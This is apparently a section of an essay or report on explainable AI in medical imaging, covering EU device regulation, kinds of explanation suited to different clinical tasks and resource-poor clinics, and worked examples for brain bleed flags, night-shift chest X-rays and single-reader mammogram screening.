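The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would revise the medical device laws and the AI Act's list of product laws. According to Taylor Wessing's *Update AI enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026), it would make the device laws the main framework for medical AI. RAPS's *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that the European Parliament's health committee has kept most of the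 proposal. The full Parliament is expected to vote in December 2026, according to Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026).

### Matching the explanation to the user and the task

Neither legal system specifies whether a designer should show a box, a measurement or a sentence. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Medical Imaging*, Savage, Sulam and colleagues (2026) propose choosing explanations that are technically robust and suited to both the user and the clinical task.

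A robust explanation shows which features affect the result and how, and it changes sensibly when the image or the model changes. Designers also need to specify what a highlighted region means. A region is *sufficient* if the model would give the same result from that region alone, and *necessary* if removing it would change the result. In the earlier example of a head CT with two bleeds, either bleed alone is sufficient for a flag, so neither is necessary. A radiologist who assumes the highlighted region is the only reason for the flag could miss the other bleed.

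Users of medical imaging AI range from specialist radiologists to nurses, and even radiologists respond differently to the same help. Savage, Sulam and colleagues suggest that software could learn from users' feedback which style, timing and level of detail they prefer. They don't think every product needs this, since a box or an outline may be enough for a narrow task, such as finding free air in the abdomen or measuring an aneurysm.

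Training the software on clinicians' preferences could backfire, because clinicians don't always recognise which explanations help them. The software might become more persuasive without helping them make better decisions. It would be safer to train it on cases with known answers and reward explanations that lead clinicians to those answers.

For the task, Savage, Sulam and colleagues distinguish four kinds of explanation:

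| Kind of explanation | Suitable task | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Finding something on the image | A box around a lung nodule |
| Measurement | Comparing a size with a threshold | The width of the aorta |
| Words | Describing features or stage | "The tumour has reached the lining of the lung" |
| Examples or altered images | Judging the whole image | Reference hands for bone age |

A measurement can be an especially good explanation in triage. For a ContaCT stroke alert, "dye visible for 42 mm, alert below 60 mm" would give the actual reason, which a specialist could check on the scan. Most deep-learning flags are not based on such a simple rule.

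The review *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* also bases the choice on the clinical question, the audience and the type of model. Neither approach gives much weight to whether the clinician can order another test, which may matter more than the format.

### Clinics without specialists or further tests

In a well-equipped hospital, a doctor who doubts an AI result can order another scan or ask a specialist. Susanto, Lyell and colleagues (2026), in *Designing AI tools to advance health equity*, argue that explanations become critical where doctors can do neither. They focus mainly on low- and middle-income countries, but note that rural and Indigenous health services in rich countries can face similar shortages.

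A rough calculation shows how much a second test can do. Suppose that software checks 1,000 chest X-rays for a collapsed lung and, as in the earlier head CT example, raises 19 correct flags and 98 false ones, so that 16% are correct. Now suppose the doctor examines every flagged patient with an ultrasound that detects 90% of collapsed lungs and correctly clears 98% of the other patients. If the two tests make their mistakes independently, about 17 patients with a collapsed lung and 2 without one will test positive on both:

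17 ÷ (17 + 2) ≈ 89%

A clinic without ultrasound is left with 16%. A mark on the X-ray would match ultrasound only if the doctor could judge the marked spot as well as ultrasound examines the chest. This is least likely in clinics without specialists.

Susanto and colleagues are right that these clinics need more support, but more explanation may not provide it. The evidence they cite for making results comprehensible mostly concerns clinicians' acceptance and opinions of AI. Greater acceptance is risky when no later test will catch a mistake. They also cite a review in which every evaluation of AI in clinical settings took place in a high-income country, so there is little direct evidence on whether more explanation would help these clinics.

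Two of their other principles may help more. AI must not slow clinicians down, because time may be their scarcest resource, and its advice must be something they can act on. They describe a tool that distinguishes strokes caused by blockages from those caused by bleeding, to help decide who needs an air ambulance. In a region without helicopters, the tool would be little use however well it explained its results. A clinic that can't scan a patient again might benefit more from a message such as "send this image to the on-call radiologist" than from a detailed heat map.

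### Three settings compared

The minimum explanations proposed below are inferences from the evidence so far. No law sets them, and no experiment has tested them as complete designs.

| | Brain bleed flag for a radiologist | Chest X-ray for an emergency doctor at night | Mammogram routed to one reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time available | Minutes | Minutes to hours | Days |
| Cost of a false alarm | Wasted search time | Unnecessary treatment or tests | Unnecessary recall or biopsy |
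| Cost of a miss | Usually a later reading | Patient may go home untreated | Cancer found later |
| Skill in reading the image | High | Moderate | High |
| Back-up | Full reading, colleagues, repeat scan | Examination, ultrasound, later report | Few checks if nobody recalls the woman |
| Visibility of the finding | Usually good once marked | Varies | Often nothing to mark |

### A worklist flag for brain bleeds

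When a flag moves a head CT up the worklist, the radiologist only has to decide whether to open the scan next, and "suspected brain bleed" is enough information to do so. A longer explanation would delay the reading without changing that decision, and a mark on the image could narrow the radiologist's search too early.

A radiologist who reads a flagged scan and finds no bleed needs more explanation. In Moscow, about 1 in 25 of these disputed flags was correct, so a hospital has good reason to want a second look but can't expect the radiologist to search the whole scan again every time. Marking the suspicious spot on one slice would let the radiologist compare it with what they have already seen. If two separate places triggered the flag, the software should mark both.

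A sufficient explanation would therefore need only to name the suspected finding at the start and, if the radiologist disagrees, show a marked slice for each suspected bleed. The hospital should also tell its radiologists how often flags are correct there and what usually causes false ones.

The slice can leave out some of what influenced the network, because the radiologist has read the whole scan and only needs to settle a disagreement about one place. But the manufacturer has to test whether the marks usually fall on the finding, because if they often miss it, radiologists will look in the wrong place and dismiss real bleeds.

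An American product with only a triage clearance could name the suspected finding but not identify the slice that shows it. That is enough for reordering the worklist, but not if the hospital also expects the flag to catch bleeds that radiologists overlook.

### A chest X-ray on the night shift

An emergency doctor may be treating a breathless patient at 3 a.m. when software flags a possible collapsed lung on an X-ray that the radiologist won't report on until morning. If the patient is deteriorating quickly, the doctor may have to act on the physical examination alone, and should not be delayed by an explanation of the X-ray. If the patient is stable, the doctor has time to check the software's finding.

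"Suspected collapsed lung" isn't enough here, because treatment can involve putting a tube into the chest, which may injure a patient who didn't need it. A mark on the image would help by showing which side to examine and where to look for the edge of the lung. But the marked line might be a fold of skin, and a moderately skilled doctor may not be able to tell the difference. In the AI-REACT experiment, marked images made readers more willing to report abnormalities but also led to more false alarms.

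The doctor therefore needs to see on the screen the name of the finding, a mark on the image, the share of such flags that are correct in that hospital, and a next step. The next step could be a bedside ultrasound for a stable patient, or a call to a radiologist if the ultrasound is unclear. A general heat map would add little, and a paragraph of fluent reasoning could make a wrong flag more convincing.

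A result without a flag also needs a short explanation. If the software checks only for a collapsed lung, the screen should show that the software has not checked for pneumonia or a blood clot. Otherwise, a doctor might treat "no finding" as a reason to send the patient home. The screen should also show how often the software misses a collapsed lung, because a small one may be invisible to both the software and the doctor.

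In a clinic with no ultrasound, no second X-ray and nobody to call, perhaps no explanation would make the flag safe to act on by itself. The doctor would have to rely mainly on the patient's symptoms and examination. Arranging for a radiologist elsewhere to look at the image would help more than redesigning the overlay.

### A mammogram with one reader

Here the software has given a mammogram a low score, so one radiologist will read it instead of two. The case is not an emergency, so the radiologist could spend an extra minute on an explanation. But an extra minute for each of 70,000 examinations would add almost 1,170 hours of work and undo much of the time saved.

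There is also little to explain on the image, because the software has usually found nothing suspicious. A heat map of a normal mammogram could highlight harmless tissue, and part of the score may come from patterns that radiologists can't see. The decision to leave out the second reader is what needs justifying, and that depends on what happens to large numbers of women with similar scores.

Suppose that 1 in 1,000 women with low scores has a cancer visible on the mammogram. One reader misses a fifth of these cancers, and a second reader would have caught half of those. Using one reader then misses

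0.001 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.0001,

or one extra cancer per 10,000 women. A radiologist who reads 5,000 low-score mammograms a year would miss one of these cancers every two years on average, and might never hear about it. Only the screening programme can tell whether the routing is safe, by counting the cancers that appear before the next screening round.

The radiologist should at least know that nobody else will read the mammogram, how many cancers later appeared among women with the same score, and how to request a second reader. The programme could show the score only after the radiologist has recorded a first opinion, to reduce the risk that a low score makes them search less carefully. Marks on the image are useful when the software has found a suspicious area, but the radiologist may still need more images or a biopsy to determine whether it is cancer.

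The MASAI results are reassuring about this use of Transpara, since the rate of cancers found between screening rounds was no worse than with two readers. A programme with different software, mammography machines or patients would need its own figures. It should also tell women that software helps decide how many radiologists read their mammograms, because a woman who receives a normal result has no other way of knowing that only one radiologist read hers.
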